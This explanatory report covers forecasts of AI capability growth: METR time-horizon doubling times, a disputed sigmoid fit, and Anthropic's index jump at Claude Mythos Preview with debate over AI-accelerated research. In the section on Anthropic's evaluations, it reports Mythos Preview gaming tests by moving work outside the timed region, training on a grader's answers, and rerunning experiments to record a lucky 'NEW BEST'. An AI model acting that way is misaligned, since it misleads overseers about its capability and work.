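Predicting whether growth will continue at a steady exponential rate is harder than telling whether the rate changed in the past. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss fitted a single statistical model to METR's task results to estimate each task's difficulty and each AI model's ability together. Moss then tried four shapes for the growth of ability over time: a straight line, which corresponds to exponential growth in time horizons; a quadratic curve, which speeds up; a power law, which can speed up or slow down; and a saturating curve, which levels off at a ceiling.

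All four curves fitted the data about equally well, including on a standard estimate of how well each would predict data left out of the fit, but their forecasts differed much more. The straight line gave a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 5.1 months. The table shows when each curve reaches a 50% time horizon of one month and of 125 years of human work, with 95% intervals in brackets.

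| Curve | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

Each interval is calculated assuming its curve is correct, so none includes the risk of having picked the wrong curve. For distant forecasts, that risk is larger than the others. The straight line and the quadratic give dates ten months apart for the first threshold and more than two and a half years apart for the second. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date, but the data barely changed the initial guess about that date.

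A METR researcher replied that METR's data go back to 2019 and that most of these shapes would fit the early years badly. The researcher expected a straight line and a slightly steepening power law to do best over the whole period. Moss added the older data and found that the four curves still fitted about equally well. But the longer record had a visible kink around when METR's newer data begin, and no single smooth curve matched it well. Moss did not test a line with a breakpoint, so the reanalysis doesn't contradict Epoch AI's finding that separate lines predict best.

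### The sigmoid dispute

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) saw a coming slowdown in the same chart. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, they fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts out exponential and then flattens, to the horizons of 15 frontier models released up to November 2025. They put the curve's turning point at June 6, 2025, eight months before their paper appeared, whereas Kwa and colleagues had put the turning point of such a curve far in the future.

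The two results differ partly because the fits measure error on different scales. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, so a 20% error counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues minimized squared errors in the horizon itself. On that scale, a 20% error is 0.4 seconds for a two-second horizon and 24 minutes for a two-hour one, so the newest few models almost entirely determine the curve. The sigmoid had a much smaller squared error than METR's exponential, but METR did not fit its exponential to minimize that error, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair.

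They also proposed an explanation with a second model, in which a system's time horizon depends on its basic ability multiplied by a boost from reasoning, each following its own sigmoid. They proved that the product of several sigmoids can look exponential as long as new ones keep starting. The model put the inflection point for basic ability in November 2024 and the one for reasoning on June 6, 2026. Its forecast closely matched METR's until about July 2026, then flattened unless there was another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning.

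METR's measurements contradicted the June 2025 turning point almost immediately. A sigmoid's ceiling is twice its height at the turning point. On the tasks Ge and colleagues used, METR measured 94 minutes for o3, released shortly before that date, and 138 minutes for GPT-5, released shortly after. A sigmoid with its turning point between those values would level off between three and five hours. Claude Opus 4.6 came out four days before the date on the paper, and even the lower bound of METR's estimate for it, 5.3 hours, is above that range. Gains should also have shrunk after the turning point, but on METR's enlarged task set they grew from about an hour and a half between o3 and GPT-5 to about seven hours between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

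The forecast of a plateau from mid-2026 has not held up either, since METR's updated chart in November 2026 showed time horizons still rising on tasks that a computer can check. Ge and colleagues had presented the forecast as a plausible alternative, not a firm prediction, and called continued exponential growth plausible too. A later version of their paper, for the machine-learning conference ICML, has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, and repeats the claim about the turning point.

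*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, uses the paper as its main example of a common mistake. Every exponential trend must flatten eventually, but forecasters keep predicting that the flattening is about to start. For years, official projections showed falling birth rates soon leveling off and the growth of solar power soon stalling, but both trends continued. The best way to predict when a trend will flatten is to understand what drives it, just as an engineer who understood a type of jet engine could have predicted its top speed.

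For someone without that understanding, the essay recommends Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which a trend has even odds of lasting as long again as it already has. The essay dates the current era of AI progress to 2019, so the rule gives it even odds of lasting about seven more years and a 22% chance of changing within two. The result depends heavily on the starting date. If the trend began with the first reasoning models in September 2024, it was less than two years old in mid-2026, and the chance of a change within two years was more than half. If it began with Opus 4.6, 61 days before Mythos Preview, the rule would have given even odds of a change within another 61 days.

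## Claude Mythos Preview and the models that followed it

Later models showed that the April jump was not a fluke, but also that progress had not tripled in speed. Between October 2025 and November 2026, scores on Anthropic's index, the AECI, rose at about 29 points a year, roughly 1.9 times the earlier pace. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's own data, and people who accept the figures still disagree about the cause.

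### How Anthropic measured the jump

For the AECI trend in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, Anthropic scored each model separately in each setting, for example with and without step-by-step reasoning, and kept only the best result. This favors lucky scores and so exaggerates a model's capability, and the exaggeration is greater for newer models if they have more settings to choose from.

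Anthropic described the slope ratio as relatively stable when leaving out groups of benchmarks or models, but moving the breakpoint from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 raised the ratio from 1.86 to about 4.3. The error bars for Mythos Preview's score are also limited, because they show how much the score depends on the benchmarks Anthropic had but not how harder benchmarks would have changed it.

### Other measures of the same model

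Anthropic's tests of AI research skills give a rough check on the index. The table shows three successive models' results on five of these tests.

| Test | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting a time series (error, lower is better) | 5.71 | 5.8 | 4.55 |
| Speeding up the training of a language model | 16.5-fold | 34-fold | 51.9-fold |
| Training a four-legged robot to move (highest score) | 19.48 | 20.96 | 30.87 |
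| Writing a compiler for a new language (complex tests passed) | 69.4% | 65.8% | 77.2% |
| Internal set of research tasks | 0.604 | 0.612 | 0.65 |

On four of the five tests, Opus 4.6 did about as well as Opus 4.5 or slightly worse, and Mythos Preview did clearly better than both. On the fifth, speeding up training, Opus 4.6 doubled Opus 4.5's result, and Mythos Preview improved on that by only half. The results mostly support a real jump, but they also show how a weak predecessor can make a jump look larger. On the first four tests, Mythos Preview's gain over Opus 4.5 was about the same as its gain over Opus 4.6, but the gain over Opus 4.5 took more than twice as long.

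Cheating could have produced a false jump in scores on two of these tests. In some runs of the training test, Mythos Preview moved the work outside the timed part of the program. In the forecasting test, it found the grader's answers and trained on them. Anthropic excluded the runs in which it caught cheating, and staff checked the best remaining runs by hand. An outside group also found that Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five main insights in an unpublished machine-learning project, while Opus 4.6 found two.

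It was less clear whether the model was above trend on Epoch AI's public index. Epoch AI had not yet published a score, but Todd reported that people outside Anthropic thought the model was on trend. Anthropic's own index, however, showed about six months of progress in 2.2 months. A reader replied that both results came from the same data, because the outsiders had converted Anthropic's scores to the public scale. Forecasting AI Futures found that one such conversion, which Ramez Naam made with help from Claude Opus, gave the older Claude 3 Opus a score that didn't match its public one.

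Both results can be right if they are based on different trend lines. Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with its own earlier models, whereas a trend on the public index normally includes every company. If other companies were ahead of Anthropic, a model could be well above Anthropic's trend line and still be on the trend line for all companies.

Anthropic's own trend on the public index had also changed by November. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a page of running comments that began that year, points out that Anthropic's slope on the index roughly doubled in late 2025, although the data are sparse and noisy.

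### Why Anthropic did not credit AI

Anthropic's safety policy included a threshold for AI that compresses two years of progress into one. The slope ratios of 1.86 to 4.3 were near or above that threshold, so Anthropic had to say whether AI had caused the acceleration. Anthropic concluded that AI had not caused it, though with less confidence than for any earlier model, and gave four reasons.

The most direct reason was that human researchers had made the advances behind the gain without significant help from AI, which they confirmed in interviews with Anthropic. The company acknowledged that it could give less public evidence for this reason than for the others, though it told outside reviewers more.

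Timing was another reason, since only earlier models could have helped to build Mythos Preview. An early version became available to staff on February 24, six weeks before the announcement, so its effect on later models was still unknown. This is a good argument about the cause of the April jump, but it doesn't help predict what would happen next.

Anthropic also followed up on staff claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own, and found that the contributions were real but smaller than first thought. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Separately, the model once ran about 160 extra experiments on a piece of software, many with identical code, to get a lucky measurement. It recorded one unusually fast run as a "NEW BEST", although it had noted that the typical time was higher. Only one of 18 staff surveyed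 thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher.

The remaining reason was that staff reported a fourfold productivity gain, but Anthropic calculated that doubling the pace of progress would take a gain roughly ten times larger.

That last figure is debatable. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives a simple model of the same question. Cotra works at METR but did not work on its assessment of Anthropic. The model treats progress as coming partly from better algorithms and partly from more training compute, meaning the amount of computation used to train a model. Suppose that algorithms normally supply a share a of progress. If AI makes algorithms improve m times as fast and training compute grows as before, the overall pace relative to the old one is

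pace = a × m + (1 − a)

Cotra estimates that doubling the overall pace of progress would require algorithms to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, if they account for between one half and two thirds of progress. If researchers' work and computing power for experiments matter equally, the speedup in algorithms is the square root of the productivity gain. A fourfold productivity gain would then make algorithms improve twice as fast and raise the overall pace to 1.5–1.7 times the old one. This is consistent with Anthropic's view that the effect was less than a doubling.

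In Cotra's model, a productivity gain from AI of about 6 to 9 times is enough to double the pace of progress at first, while Anthropic estimates that it would take a gain of roughly 40 times. Anthropic's figure makes sense only if researchers' work matters much less than computing power. If Cotra's assumptions are closer to the truth, Anthropic was already fairly near its threshold in April.

### What Claude Opus 4.7 added

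Nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7. Its system card places the model 1.0 point above the trend line through the eight earlier record-setters, compared with 5.8 points for Mythos Preview. That line ends at Opus 4.6 and has a slope of 13.6 points a year. The Mythos Preview card gave a slope of 15.7 for the trend up to the same model. The two estimates differ by 13% because the index changes whenever Anthropic refits it.

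Not every new Claude model shared Mythos Preview's jump, but this is only weak evidence against an acceleration. If the growth rate had doubled when Opus 4.6 came out, a frontier model would have been only 2.6 points above the old trend line by April 16. Opus 4.7 was 1.6 points below that level, a gap that ordinary measurement error and scatter could produce.

Opus 4.7 also came out too early to show whether Mythos Preview was speeding up research. Anthropic's staff had used Mythos Preview for only 51 days by then, and most of the work on Opus 4.7 was probably complete before they started. Anthropic may also have trained Opus 4.7 partly on Mythos Preview's outputs. If so, part of its score came from the larger model, and its position on the line is even weaker evidence of how fast models of its own size were improving.

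Because Opus 4.7 did not beat Mythos Preview, it had no effect on Anthropic's slope ratio. Only later record-setters could change that.

### METR's assessment in November

METR's *Independent Assessment*, published on November 5, covers those later models, including some that Anthropic had not released. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's team was the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. The team interviewed about 15 staff and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, hiring and AI use. METR took no payment. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR worked from records and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

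METR's main estimate is a 1.9-fold acceleration in AECI scores, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa notes that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. Different assumptions about how benchmark difficulty is distributed gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of them fitted the data about equally well. A ratio of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration, so the confidence interval understates the uncertainty in the benchmark results.

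After also considering other evidence, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A ratio near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that the estimate could be too high because Anthropic may have tuned its models to the benchmarks and because its earlier progress may have been unusually slow.

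The dates could also have affected the ratio. For a model that Anthropic never released, METR used the day it became available to most employees. This works well if METR also uses internal dates for released models, but if it uses their public dates, the newest models look too early by comparison. Mythos Preview was available internally 42 days before its announcement. An error of that size at the end of a one-year window would inflate the slope by about 13%, making a true ratio of 1.7 appear as 1.9.

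Anthropic's redactions prevent readers from checking most of the reasoning. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could speed up other developers. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

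The missing evidence might not settle the matter, since METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were uncertain about it. But METR based its view of the cause mainly on that evidence, so outsiders have to judge the view largely by how much they trust METR.

### A jump, a faster trend, or both

The later models can be used to test the explanations for the April jump. If the old line continued at about 15 points a year from October 2025, METR's trend of 29 points a year would be about 14 points above it by October 2026. The table compares this gap with what each explanation predicts for the end of that month.

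| Explanation for the April jump | Predicted points above the old line |
|---|---|
| Measurement error | 0 |
| Progress brought forward | 0 |
| Level shift | 5.8 |
| Slope change since Opus 4.6 | 25 |
| METR's fitted trend | About 14 |

The comparison is approximate because Anthropic had refitted its index by then and METR's trend begins before Opus 4.6. Still, 14 points is far more than a level shift would have produced and far less than a permanent change to the April growth rate would have. Forecasts that Mythos Preview's lead would vanish were wrong, as were forecasts that extended the line from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

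Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that the public models alone fit a step at Mythos Preview with otherwise unchanged growth. The unreleased internal models don't fit that account, because they kept rising faster than the old trend. Adding them raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7, in the system card for a Haiku model, to about 1.9. RSI, in the title, stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors.

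A jump and a faster trend could also have happened together. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew METR's chart without the mid-sized Sonnet models. A jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fitted the data quite well. With a jump of 5.8 points, this fit gives an excess of about 11 points by the end of October, not far from METR's 14.

Opus 4.7 supports the combined explanation. If every Claude model had sped up in October 2025, Opus 4.7 should have been about six or seven points above the old trend line, but it was one point above. The old trend line included Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which would hide some of the acceleration, but probably not most of it. A simpler reading is that Anthropic introduced a larger class of model in April, which caused a jump, and that growth was also faster afterward.

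The two versions' forecasts differ modestly. Continuing METR's trend for another year adds 29 points, while the combined version adds about 25. If the jump had been the full explanation, the next year would add only about 15.

### Why the lower April ratio held up

Anthropic's April ratio of 1.86, with the breakpoint at Opus 4.5, is almost identical to METR's 1.9. The slopes after the breakpoint are also almost identical, at 28.8 and 29 points a year. The next table lists the main estimates.

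| Estimate | Slope ratio |
|---|---|
| Anthropic in April, breakpoint at Opus 4.6 | 4.28 |
| Anthropic in April, breakpoint at Opus 4.5 | 1.86 |
| Anthropic's Haiku card | About 1.7 |
| METR in November, main analysis | 1.9 |
| METR, other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, all developers included | 1.4 |
| dprkay, with a jump at Mythos Preview | 1.63 |

The estimate of 1.86 did better than 4.28 because it was based on three models released over 134 days, while 4.28 was based on two released 61 days apart. Measurement error and a single jump both affect an estimate less when it covers a longer period.

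The close match is partly luck, though. If each score had a typical error of one point, the late slope in April would have had a standard error of about 4 points a year, ignoring any constraint that made the two lines meet. A 95% interval for the ratio would run from about 1.4 to 2.3. Even if the true ratio were 1.9, the April estimate would have been within 0.05 of it only about one time in six. With typical errors of two points, the interval would include a ratio of 1, which means no acceleration.

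Some agreement between the estimates was also likely because METR's period since October 2025 includes the same three models that produced the April figure. Dividing 28.8 by the revised old slope of 13.6, instead of 15.5, gives a ratio of 2.1, which makes the match look less remarkable. Nobody in April knew which breakpoint would prove best. Forecasting AI Futures used a threefold speed-up, roughly the middle of Anthropic's range, for its main scenario.

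### What caused the acceleration

A larger training run is a natural explanation for the April jump. Around March 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering) predicted that training compute would increase substantially that year, with large returns, and that most of the increase would go to pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. Mythos Preview's high price also suggested that it was much larger than Opus 4.6.

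*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration since October 2025. This rules out compute as the main cause of the yearlong trend, but it could still have been a cause of the April jump. A company whose computing power grows steadily can use it unevenly, by training several models of similar size and then a much larger one. Scores would then jump when it released the larger model.

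METR thought, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was probably responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It judged that other factors had played a large part in late 2025, which is consistent with Anthropic's April account of human discoveries. If the contributions are additive and the overall pace had doubled, then without AI Anthropic would have been improving its models at about 1.2 times the old pace, and AI would have multiplied that by about 1.7.

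EconoTimes reports that METR had no decisive evidence on AI's role and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. According to Brinsa, one researcher described trying many more ideas because AI had made experiments quicker to set up, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff estimated an average productivity gain of about 12 times in October, up from about four times in April. METR gave these polls little weight.

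In Cotra's model, a 12-fold gain is at least compatible with a doubled pace. It would at first raise the pace to 2.2 to 2.6 times the old one. But faster research uses up the easier discoveries sooner, so researchers need more and more help to maintain the same pace. Allowing for this, Cotra estimates that sustaining a doubling takes a gain of around 10-fold. The agreement is encouraging, but both numbers are rough and neither shows that AI caused the change.

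Anthropic's view had also changed since April. Brinsa reports that Anthropic wrote in its public risk report in August that AI was speeding up research "but not yet by a factor of 2", while in the private version it gave a central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

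Cotra thinks Anthropic has now crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. The July version of the policy sets that threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much, and AI must be a plausible cause of the acceleration. METR's ratio uses Anthropic's average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, which may be lower than its fastest sustained pace. The threshold also covers acceleration that the company expects, so Anthropic could meet it before any chart shows a doubling.

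nostalgebraist offers a different explanation for the change in late 2025. The field's progress on the public index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when reasoning models appeared, but most of that acceleration came from OpenAI. Anthropic showed no similar change until about a year later, when its own slope roughly doubled. The best score in the field therefore did not speed up twice, to four times its original rate. Each company sped up once, and Anthropic may simply have gained the benefits of large-scale training for reasoning later than OpenAI did.

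This would help explain why METR's ratio falls to 1.4 when it includes all developers. It also fits METR's view that causes other than AI assistance mattered in late 2025. It doesn't explain why METR thought AI was responsible for most of the acceleration a year later, but Anthropic redacted the evidence for that view.

The two explanations lead to different forecasts. OpenAI's progress stayed roughly linear after its acceleration in 2024, so if Anthropic's follows the same pattern, its index should keep rising at about 29 points a year. If AI assistance is the main cause, better models should speed up research further, and the slope should keep getting steeper. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent this over the next year. Six more months would add about 14.5 points at the current pace, or about 29 if the pace doubled again. That difference should be detectable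 even with these imprecise scores.

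## What followed earlier jumps and how forecasts fared

Sudden jumps in technology have often come with faster growth, although the best-documented jumps are far larger than the one in April 2026. The record of AI forecasts is shorter but more directly relevant. Since early 2025, rates based on two or three years of models have predicted later progress much better than rates based on a few weeks or months.

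### Jumps in the history of technology

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, looked for abrupt progress in 37 technological trends, including the height of the tallest structure and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. It measures a jump by extending the earlier trend, usually as a straight line or an exponential curve, and calculating how many years that trend would have taken to reach the new level. If a record had been rising by one meter a year and someone suddenly beat it by 50 meters, the jump would count as about 50 years of progress.

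Ten events each equalled more than 100 years of earlier progress, and another five each equalled between 10 and 100 years. AI Impacts calls these fifteen jumps "robust", meaning clearly outside any plausible extension of the earlier trend. Another 48 events were at least ten years ahead of its best guess of the trend, but the earlier trends were too unclear for this to be remarkable.

The SS Great Eastern, a ship that weighed about five times as much as any before it, was one of the ten largest jumps. AI Impacts had no full record of the largest ships, so it used the growth of British warships instead. That growth was closer to a hyperbola, which steepens faster than an exponential, and the Great Eastern was 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. Against a linear or exponential trend, it was about 400 years ahead. The ship was a commercial failure, and by many measures nobody built a larger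 one for about forty years.

The first superconductor, a material that carries electricity without resistance when cold enough, was discovered in 1911 and worked only below 4.2 kelvin. The record rose gradually over the following decades. In 1986, researchers found a new kind of superconductor, a ceramic that worked at around 30 kelvin. This was surprising given existing theory but not far above the trend. A related material passed 90 kelvin the next year, and others had reached about 125 kelvin by 1988. The 1986 record alone would not have revealed this faster progress. AI Impacts treats it as a case where a new technology brought a new rate of progress.

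Fifteen of the trends had at least one fairly sharp change in growth rate, and in fourteen of those, a change coincided with a jump. AI Impacts infers that a jump greatly raises the chance of more fast progress, but calls this a quick observation that needs checking. Epoch AI found both a jump and a steeper slope when reasoning models arrived in 2024, which fits the pattern.

The figure of fourteen out of fifteen is the share of changes in growth rate that came with a jump. A forecaster who has just seen a jump needs to know how often jumps come with a change in growth rate. If the fourteen coincidences involved fourteen different events, they would be 22% of the 63 jumps of all kinds. The true share could be higher, because a trend may have had several such jumps. To judge whether jumps help predict changes in growth rate, the forecaster would also need to know how often growth rates change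 at other times.

Some jumps happen because a technology crosses a threshold. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest passenger liner. Aircraft had been getting faster since 1903, but until then none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles across the ocean, so years of progress showed up in the record for crossing speed all at once. A company produces the same effect when it withholds its best models and then releases one. AI Impacts argues that people could have predicted a later jump of this kind, the first intercontinental missile, by noticing that rockets were improving faster than planes.

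The study gives only a rough base rate for AI. AI Impacts describes much of the data as somewhat unreliable and says its methods involved many judgments. It also found some cases by following up suggestions of likely jumps, so the share of its trends that had a jump can't be taken as the share for technology in general.

The historical jumps were also much larger than the one in April. Claude Mythos Preview was 5.8 index points above a trend of 13.6 points a year, or about five months ahead. AI Impacts counted only jumps of at least ten years, which would be 136 points on that index. On METR's chart, ten years of doubling every seven months would multiply time horizons by more than 100,000. The historical cases show that a jump and a faster trend can start at the same time, but they provide little evidence about jumps as small as April's.

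### How METR's doubling time changed

When METR introduced its time-horizon chart in March 2025, it estimated a doubling time of about seven months for models released since 2019. It also noted that growth might have sped up in 2024, with the horizon doubling every three to five months. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, calls that faster estimate "pretty speculative" because it was based on only six data points.

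The speed-up looked milder in August 2025. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. Growth in 2025 was about 50% faster than the historical rate. Greenblatt had earlier seen fairly compelling arguments for much faster progress, and progress at that pace could have produced a 50% horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR's estimates first passed eight hours with Claude Opus 4.6, released six months later.

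Greenblatt's figure for 2024 implies slower progress than the range METR had suggested for models since the start of that year. Both estimates use METR's data, but they cover different months and therefore different models. Because so few models set records each year, this difference is enough to make the estimates disagree widely.

In January 2026, METR used a larger task set to estimate a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 (95% interval 107 to 161). The old tasks had given 165 days (129 to 211), so the new estimate was barely inside the old interval. METR pointed out that these intervals describe how much the estimate could vary with an entirely new set of tasks, but the two sets overlap heavily. The revision was therefore larger than the overlapping intervals suggest.

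By February 20, METR had added several models, including Opus 4.6, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 had fallen from January's 131 days to about 123, with an interval from 100 to 149. akimakimov listed a fall of 43 days because that comparison started from 165, the estimate from the old tasks, which METR had already replaced in January. About 8 of the 43 days came from the February update, and the rest came from the change of tasks. In March, METR corrected its curve fitting, which moved the estimate back up to 129 days.

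In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues updated the chart again and put the doubling time at 3.6 months, or about 110 days. At that rate, horizons grow tenfold each year. The estimate is within the range of three to five months that METR had tentatively suggested 20 months earlier.

| Published | Basis | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Models since 2019 | 207 days (166–240) |
| March 2025, tentative | Models since 2024 | 3 to 5 months |
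| August 2025, Greenblatt | Models from 2025 | About 135 days |
| January 2026 | Models since 2023 | 131 days (107–161) |
| January 2026 | Models since 2024 | 89 days |
| February 2026 | Models since 2023 | 123 days (100–149) |
| November 2026 | METR's updated chart | 3.6 months (about 110 days) |

Some of the change from March 2025 to November 2026 may come from METR's updates to its tasks in January and November. The January update shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, so the difference between 123 and 110 days is too small to show that growth sped up between February and November.

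The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, also cut its estimated doubling time for cybersecurity tasks, from 8 months to 4.7. This raises estimated yearly growth from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. The cut is proportionally about as large as METR's, from its original 207 days to 131. Because the two organizations found faster growth on different sets of tasks, an oddity in one set is a less likely explanation.

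These estimates apply to tasks that a computer can grade. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November exercises on judgment, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A forecaster who applied the 3.6-month doubling time to that kind of work would be assuming that skills transfer from coding, and METR's chart can't show whether they do.

### Forecasts that started from the longer trend

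On January 14, 2026, before the new task set came out, Ajeya Cotra of METR published a forecast of the longest horizon a model would reach by the end of the year. The strongest model METR had measured at that point, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra raised that to a median of 24 hours to allow for a possible recent speed-up, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40.

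Starting from five hours when Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, Cotra's median forecast implies a doubling time of about 178 days, and the 80th percentile implies about 134. Two weeks after the forecast, and before Opus 4.6 came out, METR's new estimate of the doubling time since 2023 was 131 days, slightly shorter than in Cotra's fast case.

*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, published on March 5, withdrew Cotra's forecast after seven weeks. Opus 4.6 already had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra no longer found it plausible that AI agents would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks after ten more months. Cotra's new guess was a horizon of more than 100 hours by the end of the year, if METR could measure one that long.

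Cotra's new guess of 100 hours at the end of December requires a doubling time of about 107 days, starting from 12 hours in early February. That is close to METR's November estimate of 110 days. Extending the 58-day doubling time between the last two Claude models would have given about 600 hours. Much of Cotra's revision came from the higher starting point, since 12 hours in February grows to about 43 hours by the end of the year even with the original 178-day doubling time.

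METR's later results support the revision but aren't precise enough to score it. Its May measurement of Mythos Preview was too imprecise to rule out a horizon of 24 hours. The trend is stronger evidence. If horizons grew at the November rate from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, they would reach about 95 hours by the end of December. Opus 4.6 may have been unusually good for its date, but a more cautious calculation, starting from the 7.4 hours that akimakimov's trend line gives for February, still reaches about 59 hours, well above Cotra's original 80th percentile.

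Cotra also explains why past doubling times might become a poor guide. A one-hour debugging job is hard to divide among several people, but most projects that take months can be broken into parts. If AI agents could divide projects this way, then once they reliably managed tasks of around 80 hours, they might make steady progress on projects of almost any length. Measured horizons would then rise sharply without a matching improvement in skill. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough could itself take two months.

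Other forecasters expected growth to slow. The LessWrong post on METR's January update put the recent doubling time at 3.5 months, or about 10-fold growth a year, and its author's best guess was that the doubling time would return to seven months during 2026 and 2027. The author argued that companies had gained a lot by rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, but could not keep expanding it so quickly once it used a large share of their computing power.

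One reader thought the slowdown had already appeared in METR's 80% horizons, which seemed to have returned to their earlier slope after o3, but the 50% horizons showed no such change. By November, METR's estimate of the doubling time was 3.6 months, almost the same as the 3.5-month pace the author had expected to end. The forecast could still prove right because it allowed for the slowdown to come in 2027, but there was little sign of it in the first year.

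The post also calculates the effect of a temporary speed-up. If horizons doubled every 3.5 months instead of every seven for two years, they would end up about ten times as long as on the old trend. By AI Impacts' measure, the field would then be two years ahead of that trend. This is several times the lead that the April jump produced, and a steady speed-up would produce it without any single release standing out.

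### Rates read from a few weeks or months

In February 2026, akimakimov fitted an exponential to the "last 6 months" of METR's records and got a doubling time of 45.5 days. The fit covers under three months of releases, because GPT-5 came out on August 7, 2025, about two weeks too early to be included, and no model that beat it came out until November.

Starting the window two weeks earlier, to include GPT-5, doubles the estimated doubling time to 90 days. On the figures METR had then published, horizons rose from 214 minutes for GPT-5 to 870 for Opus 4.6, or 2.02 doublings in 182 days. The fit to the shorter window had an R² of 0.973, so the points lay very close to the line. But a close fit is easy to get with so few points, and it doesn't show that the window was well chosen.

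The journal based its projections on a steepening curve fitted to all the data, rather than on the 45.5-day doubling time. The curve's doubling time fell from 182 days in mid-2024 to 117 in early 2025 and 77 in February 2026. Extending it gave a horizon of about 283 hours in December 2026, compared with roughly 60 to 95 hours at METR's November rate. A steepening curve can fit past data well and still quickly become inaccurate, because the effect of any error in how fast it steepens grows with every month of the forecast.

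The most extreme figure came from the April jump. Forecasting AI Futures applied its threefold speed-up to a doubling time of three months to get one month. The article then added seven doublings to its 87-hour figure for Mythos Preview:

87 × 2⁷ = 11,136 hours

That is about 278 working weeks, or 5.3 years of full-time work. By mid-2027, models in this scenario would complete tasks that take a person 300 years. The author did not consider the scenario likely and warned against putting much confidence in extrapolations from so little data.

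The calculation also mistakenly allows seven months between the April 7 announcement and the end of the year, when there were nearly nine. Using the correct period raises the result from 11,136 to almost 39,000 hours, about 3.5 times as much, because the assumed growth is so fast.

METR's later work contradicts the scenario. If horizons had doubled monthly from April, June's models would have had horizons of around 350 hours, but METR judged Claude Mythos 5 to be roughly on trend that month. In November, METR estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months, more than three times the scenario's one month.

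### Which windows gave the best forecasts

The next table compares the growth rates with METR's November estimate. The last column shows the calculated horizon at the end of 2026 if Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon is extended at each rate from the model's release.

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Growth rate relative to November's | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | METR in March 2025, models since 2019 | 0.5 | 36 hours |
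| 131 days | METR in January 2026, models since 2023 | 0.8 | 68 hours |
| 123 days | METR in February 2026, models since 2023 | 0.9 | 77 hours |
| 110 days | Kinniment and colleagues in November 2026 | 1 | 95 hours |
| 89 days | METR in January 2026, models since 2024 | 1.2 | 156 hours |
| 45.5 days | akimakimov, last six months | 2.4 | 1,800 hours |
| One month | Forecasting AI Futures, hypothetical | 3.6 | 22,000 hours |

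The windows of two or three years gave growth rates within about 25% of the November rate. The six-year window gave about half the November rate, and the shortest windows gave two to four times the November rate. The errors look far larger in the last column because they compound. A growth rate 2.4 times too high produces a horizon about 19 times too long after 11 months.

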